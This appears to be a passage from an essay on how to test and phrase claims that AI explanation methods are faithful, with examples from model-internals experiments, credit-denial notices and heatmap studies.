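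One proposal is that a check should be able to refute the explanation, and that the system that writes the explanations should have had no chance to adapt to the check during training. The proposed checks are modeled on an experiment with Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and an analysis of its internals suggested that it first identified Texas and then Austin. When they replaced the internal feature for Texas with one for California, it answered "Sacramento". If the explanation had been wrong, the answer would probably have been something else.

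Šekrst and Geld propose splitting a natural language autoencoder's description into two fields, one that identifies a state and one that claims what the state does. They would mark the second as a hypothesis until it had passed a check of this kind. The strictness needed depends on the stakes. Someone looking for ideas could work with unchecked descriptions, but an auditor should put a claim on record only after it has passed.

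Some claims have no such check, such as the claim that a model believes someone is testing it. An auditor would have to leave these marked as hypotheses, perhaps forever.

Another of their recommendations is less convincing. They propose measuring how often descriptions are wrong about things researchers can check, such as the contents of a text, and using that rate as a lower bound on the error rate for claims about the model's reasoning. Claims about reasoning are harder to verify, but they aren't necessarily wrong more often, so the measured rate is a useful warning rather than a lower bound.

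### Choosing a measure for credit denials

Shanklin and colleagues address how to choose between faithfulness measures, which the other proposals leave open. Someone has to choose because, as they prove, respected measures can rank explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the choice should depend on what the explanation says, which rules apply to it and what purpose it serves. They try this approach on the notices that US lenders must send to rejected applicants.

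The official interpretation of the rules requires the stated reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", but it doesn't prescribe a method for selecting them. In 2025, the regulator withdrew guidance on how this duty applies to complex algorithms, but the duty remains. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. The procedure uses Shapley values to divide the difference between their scores among the applicant's weaknesses, and the notice lists the weaknesses with the largest shares.

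In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and a high use of available credit raise the applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5.

| Weakness | Share under the bank's procedure | Improvement from correcting it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
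| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name late payments and recent inquiries. But if the figure for credit use was wrong, correcting it would help the applicant more than improving either of those, and the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. This counts against the procedure, because one purpose of the notices is to help people find errors.

Ranking weaknesses by how much correcting each one alone helps doesn't work in general. If either a short history or high credit use is enough for the full penalty, correcting only one of them changes nothing. Both then score zero, even though together they may have caused the rejection. Shanklin and colleagues don't resolve this problem.

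They conclude that the reference profile should be an applicant who only just qualified, because the notice explains why the lender rejected the application instead of approving it. The choice of profile can change the main reason given for the rejection. In an invented example, a lender's score adds one point for every $10,000 of income and subtracts one for every 10 percentage points of available credit in use. An applicant earns $40,000 and uses 60% of their credit. Compared with a borderline applicant who earns $45,000 and uses 40%, they lose half a point on income and two on credit use, so credit use is the main reason. Compared with a strong applicant who earns $90,000 and uses 30%, they lose five points on income and three on credit use, so income is the main reason.

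Under this proposal, an auditor would have to write down why a measure suits the purpose, and others could challenge the reasons. But a lender could use "context" to justify whichever measure produces the most convenient notice. The rules limit this a little. For example, one of their sample methods compares applicants with people at or slightly above the passing score. The lender still has a lot of freedom where the purposes conflict, as they do for weaknesses that interact.

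### "Our method is faithful"

This sentence, or something like it, could appear in the abstract of a paper on heatmaps. A provisional version might read as follows (the results are invented):

> On the evidence so far, our heatmaps are faithful enough to show which words one BERT classifier relied on in IMDb film reviews of up to 200 words. In 300 randomly chosen reviews, deleting the five highest-scoring words lowered its confidence by 0.31 on average. Deleting five random words lowered it by 0.06, and deleting five emotional adjectives from a fixed list lowered it by 0.19 (95% interval for the heatmaps' advantage over the list: 0.08 to 0.16). The order was the same when we replaced the words instead of deleting them. When we trained the classifier to rely on a planted symbol, the heatmaps ranked the symbol first in 94% of reviews, compared with 2% for a classifier that had never learned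 it. We have not tested other classifiers, longer reviews or sarcasm. We will withdraw the claim if, in a new sample of 300 reviews, the 95% interval for the heatmaps' advantage over the list is not entirely above zero, or if the heatmaps rank a planted symbol first in fewer than 80% of reviews.

The first sentence still goes beyond the results, because a method that finds planted symbols may be worse at explaining ordinary words. But readers can now see how far the claim extends beyond the evidence and decide whether to accept it.

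The condition for withdrawal is demanding. If the heatmaps were no better than the list of adjectives, a new sample would lead to withdrawal about 97.5% of the time. If their true advantage is 0.12, as in the first sample, the interval would almost never include zero, so the claim would rarely be withdrawn.

A paper can't put all this in its abstract. A shorter version might be "Our heatmaps identify words that a BERT film-review classifier depends on, in deletion, replacement and planted-symbol tests." This leaves out the numbers but keeps the model, the task and the tests, so a journalist who quotes only this sentence will still include the most important limits.

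### Would the wording change anything?

Provisional wording is useful only if it commits researchers to work they might otherwise avoid, such as running null models or naming a result that would make them withdraw the claim. If they just add "on the evidence so far" to every claim, readers will soon learn to skip the phrase. Even with a stated condition for withdrawal, someone has to run the new test, and researchers have little incentive to refute themselves, but rivals can at least see exactly which experiment to run.

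It is also reasonable to object that a court or an auditor needs a decision. A lender must either send a notice or not, and it can't tell an applicant that the reasons are 89% likely to be right. But a decision can be definite even when the evidence isn't. Someone should rely on an explanation method if

*chance that it is faithful > cost ÷ (cost + benefit)*,

where the cost is the harm from relying on an unfaithful method and the benefit is the gain from relying on a faithful one. In the earlier example with 1,000 methods, a pass on the better test raised the chance of faithfulness to 89%. If the cost is four times the benefit, the threshold is 80%, so it makes sense to rely on the method. If the cost is twenty times the benefit, the threshold is about 95%, and it doesn't. The word "faithful" hides the difference between these two cases.

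Nobody can calculate precisely how likely it is that an explanation method that passes a test is faithful, because the rate at which unfaithful methods pass is unknown. A provisional claim is still useful because it states its limits. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a judge has a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. The judge could ask whether anyone has tested the explanation method on similar defendants. If nobody has, the judge can disregard the explanation and still decide the case.

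### Has practice changed?

The evidence is thin and comes mostly from people calling for reform. Parcalabescu and Frank list eight studies of faithfulness that appeared while their paper was awaiting publication, and say that all of them still measured self-consistency. Young writes that studies of chains of thought "routinely report single-classifier results". *The Dead Salmons* similarly complains that researchers usually publish a common score for explanations of a model's internal mechanisms without stating its uncertainty.

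Even careful researchers sometimes call explanations faithful without naming the test they used. Sun's thesis calls faithfulness an open validation problem, but its summary also describes highlighted words as poor guides to how a model uses its context "despite their high faithfulness". Elsewhere, the summary follows the proposals by naming the test by which one method's explanations count as more faithful.

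Researchers seem to have changed their experiments more than their wording. *The Dead Salmons* notes that they have introduced random baselines and other statistical safeguards, but only for particular methods. Šekrst and Geld, among the sharpest critics of natural language autoencoders, acknowledge that the technical paper supported each of its case studies with a separate method, although the public announcement was much less careful.
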